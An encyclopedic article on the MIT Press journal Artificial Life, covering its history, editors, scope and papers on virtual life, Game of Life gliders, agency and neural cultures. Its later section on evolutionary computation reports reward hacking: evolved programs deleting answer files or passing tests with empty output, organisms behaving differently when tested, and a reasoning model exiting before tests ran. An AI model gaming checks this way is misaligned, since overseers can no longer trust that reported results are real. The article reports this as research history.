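# Artificial Life, the MIT Press journal

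## What the journal is, who has edited it and what it publishes

*Artificial Life* is a peer-reviewed journal that MIT Press has published since 1993. It comes out four times a year and is the official journal of the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL). It covers artificial life, the study of life by building or simulating lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. These systems include populations of programs that copy themselves, robots, and mixtures of molecules.

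Introductions to artificial life usually start with a contrast that the computer scientist Christopher Langton drew in the late 1980s. Biology studies life as we know it, which means life on Earth, all of which runs on carbon chemistry and, as far as anyone can tell, shares a common ancestry. Biologists therefore have only one example from which to work out which features every living thing must have and which are accidents of this planet's history. Artificial life would create more examples, and so study "life as it could be". In *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*, the journal's present editors, Dorin and Stepney (2024), quote Langton's larger ambition of "a truly general theoretical biology" whose statements would hold for life anywhere and in any material. This ambition rests on the philosophical assumption that being alive depends on how matter is organised and not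 on which matter it is.

Researchers sort their work by material into "soft" artificial life (simulations and other software), "hard" (robots and other hardware) and "wet" (chemical systems synthesised in a laboratory). *Hybrid Life* (2022), an overview of the field's links with neighbouring sciences, credits the three terms to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Mark Bedau. The word "artificial" means only that people helped make the system, as the survey *Artificial life* (2021) explains, so a wet system can be as chemically real as a bacterium.

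In *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, Stepney (2025), one of the journal's editors, compared several definitions of life and drew from them an engineer's version, which goes from abstract requirements to generic designs that would meet them, and then to specific mechanisms to implement the designs. No virtual system yet satisfies all the requirements, but she thinks that engineers have made significant progress on individual mechanisms and that some existing systems are arguably "partially alive".

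### From Los Alamos to the first issues

The field got its name at a workshop that Langton organised in September 1987 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to Dorin and Stepney, the workshop drew together research done mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. Scientific American describes the researchers as scientific misfits and vagabonds to whom Langton's label gave some legitimacy. A few years later Langton became the journal's founding editor. Its first number was a double issue, which Dorin and Stepney date to winter 1993/94 and the publisher dates to fall 1993.

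Dave Cliff, then a lecturer in computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of Sussex, reviewed the first three issues for Times Higher Education. They contained only overview articles by members of the editorial board, which Cliff took to be Langton's way of defining the field's scope. Peter Schuster wrote about molecules evolving in test tubes, and Przemyslaw Prusinkiewicz about models of growth that reproduced the pigment patterns on mollusc shells. Pattie Maes and Luc Steels covered autonomous agents, and Eugene Spafford covered computer viruses. Thomas Ray argued that self-reproducing software could be a real instance of life, while Stevan Harnad doubted that a virtual environment could contain life. A year's subscription cost institutions $125, individuals $45 and students $25.

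Cliff admired most of this but saw "clouds on the horizon". He argued that a journal needs a clear identity to last, and that the scope of this one was "so wide as to verge on the nebulous". Biologists were already coming to accept computer experiments as a method, and engineers who borrowed ideas from nature could publish in established journals. MIT Press already sold two more focused titles, one on adaptive behaviour and the other on evolutionary computation (searching for solutions on a computer by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates). Cliff asked why an author with a choice would send a paper to *Artificial Life*.

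Cliff also counted Langton and 39 associates, advisors and board members on the masthead, and judged that they made up most of the influential researchers in the field. Because board members were writing for their own journal in the early issues, he said the test would be the quality and scope of the ordinary submissions that came later.

The journal has survived despite Cliff's worry, and is now in its 32nd volume. His complaint about vagueness has more support. Scientific American made a similar complaint, that the field's researchers share neither a set of tenets nor standards for evaluating the work. The society concedes in its ISAL encyclopedia that an exact definition is hard to pin down, and settles for anything that examines the properties and dynamics of life "regardless of substrate".

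### The editors

After Langton, the editor was Mark Bedau, the philosopher at Reed College in Oregon who named the soft, hard and wet divisions. Alan Dorin and Susan Stepney took over in 2021 and introduced themselves in a two-page editorial, *News from the New Co-Editors in Chief* (2021), in volume 27, issue 2.

Dorin and Stepney are both computer scientists with wide interests. Dorin works at Monash University in Melbourne, and The Conversation's *Alan Dorin* profile lists ecological simulation, artificial chemistry, electronic media art and the history of science among his subjects. According to the University of York's *Prof Susan Stepney* page, Stepney began as a postdoctoral astronomer at Cambridge, then spent about eighteen years in industry, first at GEC Marconi and later at the software firm Logica. She became a professor at York in 2002 and has been emerita there since 2024. Much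 of her research is on computing in unusual materials.

The two very probably still hold the post in late 2026. The last firmly dated evidence is "A Word from the Editors", a one-page editorial that opened the first issue of 2025, nearly two years ago. It is the latest of their joint editorials in dblp's *Susan Stepney* listing. When the Barricelli translation came out in October 2026, its translator thanked "the journal editors" without naming them.

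Most of their editorials are short introductions to an issue, but two are longer and discuss the direction of the field. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Dorin and Stepney (2023) spent five pages on the question *What Have Large-Language Models and Generative AI Got to Do With Artificial Life?* The question was worth asking because artificial life had developed around small parts and local rules, with lifelike behaviour expected to emerge from the bottom up, whereas a language model starts from an enormous amount of human writing. A year later, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Life*, called the field's adoption of language models "relatively reserved" and looked for ways in which artificial life and language models could help each other.

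The second long editorial, *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*, filled the first fifteen pages of the thirtieth volume in 2024. It starts from Langton's workshop and his definition, so the contrast between life as it is and life as it could be is still the field's reference point after more than thirty years. The editors closed the same volume with a three-page piece whose title makes plain at least one of their preferences for the field, "Artificial Life Needs More Translational Research". Translational research is a term from medicine for carrying laboratory results into practical use. Cliff had noted in the 1990s that the field had two purposes, to contribute to the theory of biology and to help develop new engineering techniques.

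### Scope, access and the society

The journal's scope is deliberately broad. Its scope statement, as reproduced in Complexity Explorer's *Artificial Life* entry, covers ascending levels of biological organisation: the origin of life, self-assembly, growth and development, evolution and ecology, the behaviour of animals and robots, social organisation, and the evolution of cultures. The statement ends with a promise to extend biology beyond life as we know it. This closing sentence nearly repeats one Langton wrote in 1987, which is quoted in *ALife and Society*, an editorial introduction to a special issue from the 2016 conference.

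A newer wording, carried on the *Artificial Life* page of the journal directory MyHuiban, changes "man-made systems" to "artificial systems" and refers to "synthesis or simulation", where the older text mentioned only synthesis. The second change matters more, because it admits work meant only to model life, not to create it. Such papers, like Prusinkiewicz's on modelling seashells, had been appearing since the first issue, so the new wording probably describes what the journal was already publishing.

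Reading the journal normally requires a subscription, and the cheapest option for an individual is likely to be joining the society, ISAL. Its *Membership benefits* page lists electronic access to every issue back to the first, with print at extra cost. The older blurb instead described society membership as included with a journal subscription. In March 2026, the society announced a pilot Global Membership Program for researchers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries who cannot afford the dues.

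Authors can also pay to make an article free for everyone, and ISAL says they can do this for articles already in print. As a result, only some papers in the archive are open.

The society has a fairly loose tie to the journal. ISAL's call for board nominations in *Announcement of ALIFE 2026 venue, dates and organizers!* (2025) listed "interfacing with the Artificial Life journal" among the board's duties, along with helping with conferences and promoting the field.

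### Journal papers and conference papers

The journal is separate from *Artificial Life Conference Proceedings*, the series that publishes papers from ALIFE, the field's yearly conference. The two are easy to confuse because MIT Press publishes both, the society supports both, and the newer scope statement describes the conference series as the journal's "companion". Each has its own editors and terms of access. Most of the proceedings since 2008 are free to read.

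The latest volume is *ALIFE 2026* (Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), from the 27th conference, held in Waterloo, Ontario, from 17 to 21 August 2026. An author's name doesn't show which series a paper belongs to. For example, two of that volume's seven editors, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Hanna Derets, published a paper together in the journal in 2025.

The citation helps distinguish journal papers from conference papers, because a journal paper has a volume and an issue. Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham's "On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness" is in *Artificial Life* 30(3), pages 390 to 416. Their "What is a Parasite?" is cited as "ALIFE 2021: 80", so it is a conference paper. *From Text to Life* is also a conference paper, although people might well cite it when discussing the field and its journal.

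The journal publishes special issues that grow out of the conferences, but they appear slowly. The one for the 2023 meeting came out in 2025, as issue 31(2). Journal work is also presented at the conferences. The schedule in *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026) marks certain presentations with a dagger as "journal talks" to distinguish them from the conference's own full papers and summaries.

### What the recent volumes contain

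Volume 31, from 2025, gives a fair idea of the ordinary submissions that Cliff wanted to see. The bibliography site researchr lists several papers on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each change state by a fixed rule, usually one that depends only on neighbouring cells. In one, Bo Yang reports self-replicating structures that emerge in a grid whose cells have only two states. Nehaniv and Derets use "Darwinian" cellular automata to study how populations survive when their habitat is disrupted. Richárd Kicsiny and colleagues use Turing machines, the abstract computers of mathematical logic, to model mutation and competition among protocells, the simple compartments that may have preceded true cells. Craig Reynolds has predators and prey evolve against each other until camouflage appears. Federico Pigozzi's "Of Typewriters and PCs" is about how complicated computers limit the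 people who use them.

Nearly all of this is soft artificial life rather than an even mix of software, robots and chemistry, though a handful of titles from two issues is a small sample. Even the protocells are mathematical models. The papers' questions vary more than their materials. The 2024 volume, for instance, included a paper by Olaf Witkowski and Eric Schwitzgebel on whether people could have moral obligations to artificial life.

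By autumn 2026 the reserve about chatbots and related systems had eased somewhat. The new journal articles that ISAL lists for 27 October 2026 include a theoretical framework for "symbiotic alignment" between people and AI systems. They also include "Artificial Life and How to Avoid AI Psychosis", whose title uses the popular name for delusions that take hold or deepen in long exchanges with a chatbot. A third paper, on "temporal membranes", proposes how a system might hold itself together through delays alone, with no clock and no memory.

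The same batch includes "Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes", an English translation of a 1954 paper by Nils Aall Barricelli, printed with a commentary in volume 32, issue 3 (Fall 2026). Barricelli was a Norwegian-Italian mathematician who began running evolution experiments on computers in the early 1950s, and The Gradient's *an introduction to artificial life for people who like ai* credits him with the first evolutionary algorithms ever run. The paper was his first published account of the simulations, and its original Italian title was "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione".

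Taylor (2026) says in *Barricelli translation and commentary published with free access!* that he and his co-author, Giulia Bianchi, needed two years to produce the translation and commentary. Barricelli's article predates the Los Alamos workshop by 33 years and is a good example of the scattered early work that Langton's meeting later gathered under one name. Its publication here also partly answers Cliff's question about who would choose this journal over a more specialised one, since it is hard to think of another that would print a mathematician's Italian paper on numerical evolution seven decades after it was written. The editors have made both papers free to read for the time being.

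## Whether a program can be alive and a simple system can be an agent

In the journal's first volume, Ray and Harnad disagreed over whether a program can be alive or can only represent life. Ray, an evolutionary biologist, had created Tierra, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and evolve.

### Ray's programs and Harnad's forest fire

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (volume 1, issue 1/2), Ray (1994) wanted more examples of life, as Langton did, and argued in four steps that a computer can supply them.

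1. Evolution by natural selection is the fundamental process of life. Ray's own list of requirements has only two items, self-replication and open-ended evolution, which is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things instead of settling on one solution.
2. Evolution doesn't need carbon chemistry. It can run in any medium where things copy themselves with errors and some copies do better than others, and a computer is such a medium.
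3. In a simulation, the data stand for something else, such as a population of mosquitoes or trees. The data in a self-replicating program stand for nothing else.
4. Evolving programs are therefore "not models of life, but independent instances of life".

Ray imagined a machine intelligent enough to join in the debate. It would meet neither requirement on his short list, but he couldn't deny that the process inside it was alive. So he also offered a weaker test, which is to write a long list of properties unique to life and ask whether a system has a "genuine" instance of any of them. He thought that whether people then call the system alive was a question of semantics.

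Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (volume 1, issue 3), saw no reason to deny life to a synthetic creature, built by people or machines from physical parts, if it could eat, be eaten, survive and reproduce among natural species. It wouldn't need a mind. He objected only to virtual life, which exists purely as computation.

Harnad defines computation as the manipulation of symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. The symbols have meaning because people can interpret them, like the words in a book. A computer model of a forest fire might capture everything about how fires spread, but nothing would burn. Adding equipment that reproduces the sight, smell and heat for an onlooker wouldn't make it a forest fire. Harnad thought people don't mistake a simulated fire for a real one because they can observe that nothing is burning. He thought they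 can't observe being alive in the same way, so nothing stops them from imagining that a simulation is alive.

Langton had challenged Harnad on this at a robotics meeting in Flanders. He asked what would be missing if a computer held the starting conditions of the whole biosphere and ran evolution forward until it produced a simulated Langton and Harnad having that same conversation. Harnad agreed that this was possible in principle, but said the result would still be a set of symbols that people could interpret as alive, like an extraordinarily accurate book.

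The two men disagree about Ray's third step, the claim that the data stand for nothing else. Ray has a good reply to the forest fire example. A program that copies itself really does leave two copies in memory where there was one, whether or not anybody interprets them, whereas a simulated fire gives off no heat. Selection occurs if some variants copy themselves faster and come to dominate.

Harnad can grant all this and answer that the machine contains patterns of voltage that multiply, and that people supply the names "organism", "birth" and "death". Ray also says that his programs escape the laws of thermodynamics and exist in "another universe", which Harnad can use as evidence that they aren't alive. He thinks a virtual fire isn't a fire largely because it can't spread into the surrounding world.

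Ray seems to be right that his programs evolve, but they are alive only if evolving is enough for life. His two criteria for life also struggle with ordinary cases such as the mule, which cannot reproduce but is plainly alive. The weaker claim, that a computer can contain a genuine instance of evolution, holds up better, and Harnad's argument gives little reason to doubt it.

### Beer's glider

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a definition of life based on autopoiesis, the property of a system that continually produces the parts and the boundary that make it up. The standard example is a cell. Its chemical reactions make its membrane and its molecular machinery, which in turn hold the reactions together and keep them running. The definition does not require reproduction, so a sterile mule counts as alive.

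Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, applied this idea to a very small candidate, a moving pattern in the Game of Life, in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004, volume 10, issue 3). The Game of Life is a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell on a square grid is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

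The pattern, a glider, has five live cells: a row of three, a cell above the row's right-hand end, and another diagonally up and to the left of that one. After four steps the same shape recurs one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves do not move, but a set of relations persists by re-creating itself in new cells. This is why Beer thought the glider might be a simple model of autopoiesis.

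Beer defines a glider as its live cells plus the seventeen dead cells that touch them, whereas most people would count only the live cells. Beer includes the dead cells because the live cells make the right changes only if those neighbours are dead. The dead cells also give the glider an edge, and the same updates renew both the edge and the live cells.

With the boundary fixed, Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (volume 20, issue 2), worked out every effect that a glider's immediate surroundings could have on it in one step. The 24 cells just outside the boundary can each be live or dead, which makes 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible disturbances. Beer tried them all on the glider's two alternating shapes, the "wedge" and the "rocket". Beer counted the glider as surviving if a glider was still there one step later, even one facing another way.

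Nearly all of the disturbances destroyed the glider. The wedge survived 72,440 of them and the rocket 22,496. Because 1,148 appear on both lists, at least one shape survived 93,788, or about 0.56% of the total. When Beer let the grid run by itself after the initial disturbance, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 cases lasted to a second step, and 2,241 lasted beyond the tenth.

The disturbances a glider can survive fall into six classes, according to the state they leave it in. Two classes do not affect its normal course, while the others change its shape, orientation or direction of travel. One class turns a glider in the wedge state but destroys one in the rocket state, so the outcome depends on both the disturbance and the glider's state.

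Maturana and Varela define a system's "cognitive domain" as the set of all interactions it can undergo without losing its identity. They reason that a system can know something about its surroundings only by changing in response to them and surviving the change. In this sense the glider "knows" six kinds of surroundings, and every living thing is cognitive, with or without a brain. Beer concedes that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

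The neutral phrase seems better. A stone that chips without breaking also changes and survives, and the two cases differ only in the claim that the glider produces itself. Minimal cognition, the simplest behaviour that can reasonably be called cognitive, presumably requires more than this. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo has argued that autopoiesis alone distinguishes survival from destruction but gives a system no sense of better or worse. A system would have that sense only if it regulated itself as it neared the limits of what it could survive.

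Beer replied that a glider's states already differ in what they imply for its future, since the wedge can survive over three times as many disturbances as the rocket, and that no separate mechanism for adapting is necessary. This doesn't fully answer Di Paolo, because an undisturbed glider alternates between wedge and rocket on a fixed schedule and does nothing to remain a wedge when a disturbance is near.

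### How gliders arise, and what they never need

In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (volume 26, issue 1, 2020), Beer used the same toy model to study how self-producing things get started. He filled 100-by-100 grids at random, making each cell live with probability *p*. A glider can take sixteen forms, counting rotations and mirror images, and each has five live cells and seventeen dead ones. The initial density of gliders formed by chance is therefore 16*p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁷, which is highest when *p* is 5/22, or about 0.23.

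Almost all of these accidental gliders die at the first step, and activity on the grid creates the gliders that make up the later population. Over a wide range of starting densities, this population peaks at around step 60 and then declines towards extinction over several thousand steps. A few gliders survive indefinitely, but only in two narrow ranges of *p*. Beer therefore questions whether gliders originated in a single event, and suggests studying the conditions under which creation and persistence outweigh destruction.

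The model leaves out the hardest part of being alive, which is obtaining energy and matter. A glider in an empty grid runs forever without food, and because its parts are states of cells, it never has to find material to make them from. A bacterium lasts only while energy and matter flow through it, and Beer expects this requirement to greatly raise the complexity of the simplest possible living thing. He has started on the problem by holding chosen cells on or off from outside, as a crude external supply. One pattern that would normally collapse survives when he keeps a single cell on.

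Maturana and Varela reserved the word "living" for autopoietic systems in the physical world. So even if a glider is autopoietic, it isn't alive by the definition that inspired Beer's analysis. Beer presents the glider only as a model, which Harnad would have little reason to object to.

### Testing for agency

Agency is a system's capacity to act on its surroundings for ends of its own. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* (volume 11, issue 1–2), make it about as hard to achieve as life. They start from the simplest natural cases, where a system must both construct itself and act on its environment. These have to be two aspects of one organisation, so that the chemical processes that build the system also carry out its sensing and moving.

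Some larger organisms that depend on movement have a specialised system for sensing and acting, in effect a nervous system. It operates separately from metabolism, but metabolism still has to build and maintain it. Moreno and Etxeberria therefore allow acting to be partly, but not completely, separate from self-construction.

A bacterium easily qualifies as an agent. It swims towards sugar using filaments that its own metabolism built and powers, and the sugar gives it fuel and material for growth. Without food it eventually dies, so its swimming clearly serves an end of its own.

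A wheeled robot that avoids walls acts on its surroundings, but it does not build itself. People made its motors and charge its battery, and steering well produces neither the motors nor the charge. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy, and by that distinction the robot has at most the behavioural kind. Soto goes further, arguing that the agency machines appear to show "is of external origin" and reflects the people who built them.

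The glider comes close to having the unity that the robot lacks, because the same updates renew it and move it. Its conditions for survival are also its own, since *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, a conference paper by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, derives them from the glider's organisation instead of imposing them from outside. But a glider has no metabolism, and its movement obtains nothing that it needs. It moves into a fatal neighbourhood as readily as a safe one, so it isn't an agent by Moreno and Etxeberria's standard.

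They left open whether people could build an organisation like the bacterium's, and whether agency could rest on some other principle. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno later looked for the simplest organisational and material conditions that could generate an agent, including a synthetic one. Soto thinks it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, partly because organisms are the product of a long history of reproduction. Requiring such a history seems too strict, because it would count against a synthetic bacterium that fed, grew and divided just like its natural neighbours. Harnad would have accepted that bacterium as alive.

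### Neurons that learn to avoid stimulation

In *Neural Autopoiesis*, Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020) tested how a network of real neurons might distinguish itself from the world. According to dblp, the paper is in volume 26, issue 1, alongside Beer's on the origin of gliders. The team grew neurons from the cortex of embryonic rats on a chip with 11,011 electrodes, which could stimulate and record individual cells. Each culture had 47 to 110 cells, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 in an earlier experiment by Shahaf and Marom.

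In the main experiment, the culture controlled a virtual robot moving along a line. When the robot neared a wall, the chip stimulated a few input neurons. If more than five of ten chosen output neurons then fired within a time window, the robot turned around and the stimulation stopped. The researchers picked output neurons that rarely fired together at first, so the culture had to learn the response. In a control condition, the stimulation stopped at random, whatever the neurons did.

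Over six runs with three cultures, the time taken to turn away fell quickly and then stayed low, but in the control condition it did not settle. In that condition, the input neurons kept responding to the stimulation about as much as before, while the rest of the network responded less and less, so the signal largely stopped spreading beyond the input neurons.

A harder version used a real robot, 5 cm across, in a 60 cm square arena. Only two of the five usable runs succeeded, meaning that reaction time fell by at least 30%. In the three failed runs, the response beyond the input neurons faded, as it had in the control condition.

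The evidence for this fading is suggestive but weaker than the reported statistics imply. Masumori and colleagues give p-values of 0.012 for six runs and 0.023 for three, using a signed-rank test, which compares measurements in pairs. That test cannot produce a value below about 0.016 with six pairs, or below 0.125 with three. They presumably tested a larger number of units than whole runs, such as individual neurons, but measurements from the same culture are not independent.

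The group then reproduced both effects in a simulated network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons. Its learning rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. If an output neuron's firing ends the stimulation, the input neuron tends not to fire again right afterwards, so the connection that produced the response grows stronger.

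When strengthening and weakening were equally powerful, connections from the input neurons grew in both conditions. When weakening was slightly more powerful, they grew if the network could control the stimulation and shrank if it couldn't. Too much weakening wiped out nearly all the connections, and the network learned nothing. A simple local rule can therefore produce both effects, but only within a certain range. The rule may not fully explain the living cultures, because their fading appeared at one pulse a second, whereas the simulation used 100 and a simplified two-neuron analysis required more than about 20. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch.

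They interpret an input that the network can control as part of the "self", and one that it can't control as "non-self", to be shut out. On this view, the boundary of the self can extend beyond the culture, through the robot's body, to include a wall that the network has learned to manage. In *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance*, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) later reported that avoiding stimuli can also produce informational closure. This means roughly that an observer who knows the network's current state can predict its next state little better by also knowing the environment.

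This is a real boundary of influence, but autopoiesis requires much more. In Varela's early computer model of a cell, particles joined into a membrane that constantly decayed, and the system's own reactions produced the replacements. The rat neurons learned which signals to act on and which to ignore, and the ignoring resembles what neuroscientists already call sensory adaptation. But the network didn't make its own cells or keep them alive. The researchers kept them alive in an incubator at 37°C and changed half the growth medium every week. Avoiding walls brought the neurons no food, so by Moreno and Etxeberria's conditions the culture and robot together are still closer to a robot than to a bacterium.

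### Randomness in language models

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues propose that language models have acquired a lifelike property by accident. Their manuscript is marked as a submission to *Artificial Life* and has no volume or issue number, so it doesn't count here as a journal paper.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when users fix every setting meant to make it repeatable. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The chips that run these models do many additions in parallel, and the order varies. A deep network can then amplify a tiny difference until it changes the output.

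The rest of the argument is more speculative. On this view, open-ended systems have to be unpredictable, and meaning can't affect what happens in a fully determined system. Tom Froese, one of the authors, had also argued that a repeatable digital agent has nothing at stake, because anyone can restart it without loss. Karelin and colleagues call some language models' runs "mortal" because nobody can repeat them exactly, and suggest that randomness may be part of why the models are capable. They accept that a system also has to make good use of that randomness.

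"Mortal" is used too loosely here. The term comes from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who meant a program so bound to its hardware that nobody can copy it to another machine. A language model is a file that people copy all the time. Only the particular conversation is unrepeatable, which is equally true of a series of dice rolls.

Karelin and colleagues also propose a test: if someone can remove the randomness without affecting the system's behaviour, it was playing no constructive part. Their own example may well fail this test. They note that deterministic methods exist and are usually just slower, though perhaps impractical for the largest models. Running one model both ways could show whether the unpredictable version gives better or more original answers, but they don't report such an experiment. Models became more capable and less repeatable over the same period, but that is weak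 evidence that one caused the other.

A language model is much like the wheeled robot when judged by Moreno and Etxeberria's conditions. With the right tools it can act on its surroundings, but it doesn't build or maintain the machinery it runs on, and its answers don't keep it in existence. Adding noise doesn't change this, just as making a robot's motors unreliable doesn't bring it closer to building them itself.

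The manuscript raises some doubt about Harnad's case against virtual life, which assumed that a program is the same whatever machine runs it. Here the timing of the hardware affects the output. But rounding errors don't connect a model's words to anything in the world. Harnad's remedy was to give a system a body and senses, so that its symbols would be tied directly to the things they are about.

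## What evolution in a computer finds when it is given a goal

Ray set no target for his self-copying programs, but in most evolutionary computation an engineer uses variation and selection to search for something specific, such as a robot that walks or a program that sorts numbers.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

The engineer needs a way to write each candidate solution as data, and a fitness function, which is the rule that scores candidates and so decides which ones reproduce. The algorithm then repeats a cycle:

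1. Create a population of candidates, usually at random.
2. Score each one with the fitness function.
3. Select the high scorers as parents.
4. Copy the parents with variation, by changing parts at random or by combining pieces of two parents.
5. Replace the low scorers with the offspring and return to step 2.

Suppose each candidate is a string of eight binary digits and the fitness function counts the 1s. Four random strings are 01001000, 11010010, 00110111 and 10000001, which score 2, 4, 5 and 2. The program keeps the two best. It joins the first half of 11010010 to the second half of 00110111 to make 11010111, and joins the leftover halves to make 00110010. Then it flips one random digit in each child, here the third digit of the first and the last digit of the second, to make 11110111 and 00110011, which score 7 and 4. The two parents and two children have an average score of 5, up from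 3.25 for the original four strings, and the best score has risen from 5 to 7.

In a real problem the digits might describe a robot's controller, and the score might be how far the robot walks in a simulator before it falls. The score is the only information the algorithm has about what the engineer wants.

### High scores for the wrong thing

People who use these algorithms had long swapped stories about candidates that earned high scores in ridiculous ways. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected stories like these in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (volume 26, issue 2, 2020). They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. The accounts are first-hand because the researchers behind the chosen submissions all became co-authors.

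The collection has four groups: fitness functions that failed to express what the researcher wanted, bugs that evolution exposed by exploiting them, legitimate solutions that went beyond what anyone expected, and results that resembled biology.

Karl Sims's 1994 experiment is a classic case of a bad fitness function. Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks to move the joints. He wanted them to find ways of travelling over land, so he scored their average ground speed over a simulated life of ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which converted their starting height into speed. Some added a somersault to go further. Sims had to let each creature settle before he began scoring it.

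Peter Krcah had more trouble when he tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a motionless tower. So he switched to scoring them by how far off the ground they raised the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as they toppled headfirst, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

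Software repair has the same problem. GenProg evolves fixes for faulty programs and scores each one by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked only that nothing in the output was out of order, and GenProg produced a version that passed them by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every candidate.

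Lehman and colleagues class the robot that walked without its feet touching the ground as a legitimate solution, although it resembles the cases above. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to have a large stock of different gaits, so that if it was damaged it could quickly find one that still worked. The algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. (The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip did not lower its score.) The team was wrong about which gaits were possible, but the score matched its purpose quite well, since a robot with broken feet might need such a gait.

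Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

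Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so a fair share of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### What the anecdotes can support

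Lehman and colleagues advise designers to doubt their ability to write a robust fitness function, to look for loopholes as an adversary would, and to watch the winning solutions instead of trusting the scores. They connect the stories to AI safety, where researchers worry about reward hacking, in which a system earns rewards in ways its designers never intended. They also suggest that people could use digital evolution to improve their intuitions about incentives before designing rewards for AI systems.

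A few clear cases are enough to support this advice, and the paper has plenty. Ofria's is probably the most worrying for safety, because his test to screen out a behaviour instead selected for organisms that behaved differently when tested.

The paper also concludes that surprise is common in digital evolution, but its thirty-two anecdotes can't establish this. Nobody counted the runs that went as planned, and the organisers asked people for surprising stories, then chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The same stories could have come from a field where one experiment in ten produces a surprise, or one in ten thousand.

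Anecdotes are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out loopholes that nobody noticed. Marc Schoenauer's team was delighted with some high-scoring reconstructions of underground rock until a specialist said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. Without the specialist, the team might not have noticed the problem. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised, which would help estimate the rate of surprises but would still miss the loopholes that nobody has found.

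Many of the experiments date from the 1990s and 2000s, and the paper is now best read as history, but the same fault still occurs. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model training on programming tasks had learned to exit before all the tests had run, so that faulty code could pass.

### Evolution without a target

Evolution can also run without an explicit fitness function, as in Tierra, where Ray's programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but Lehman and colleagues report that complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Others evolved immunity to these parasites, and "hyperparasites" took over the parasites' processor time to copy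 themselves.

The harder question is whether such a system would keep producing new things, which was one of Ray's two requirements for life. The journal devoted two special issues to open-ended evolution in 2019 (volume 25, issues 1 and 2). In the second of them, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, divide it into four kinds, according to what a system keeps generating:

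- **Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions.**
- **Evolution of evolvability**, meaning changes in the capacity to evolve.
- **Major transitions**, in which things that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit.
- **Semantic evolution**, or changes in meaning, such as the shifting use of tags on web services.

The editors admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective. They couldn't drop it, because Arend Hintze had contributed a very simple system that continually generates new entities, all of them statistically much the same. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020), a conference paper, responded by analysing the limitations of Hintze's model. Bedau and colleagues tried to make "interesting" measurable in a study of patents, where a new cluster of technology counted as interesting if a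 learning algorithm could detect it as statistically significant. This works for patents, but it isn't obvious how well it would apply to artificial organisms.

A fixed fitness function doesn't necessarily rule out open-endedness. In Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, a preset mathematical function can score groups of entities as well as individuals, so the number of possible things to select among rises sharply as groups form.

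Other results show how hard it is to sustain growth in complexity. Alastair Channon found that the greatest complexity of an individual in his system, Geb, rose only with the logarithm of the size of the world and the number of neurons allowed. Each step up in complexity therefore requires multiplying the size of the system. Packard and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the open-endedness of biological evolution was still beyond artificial life models.

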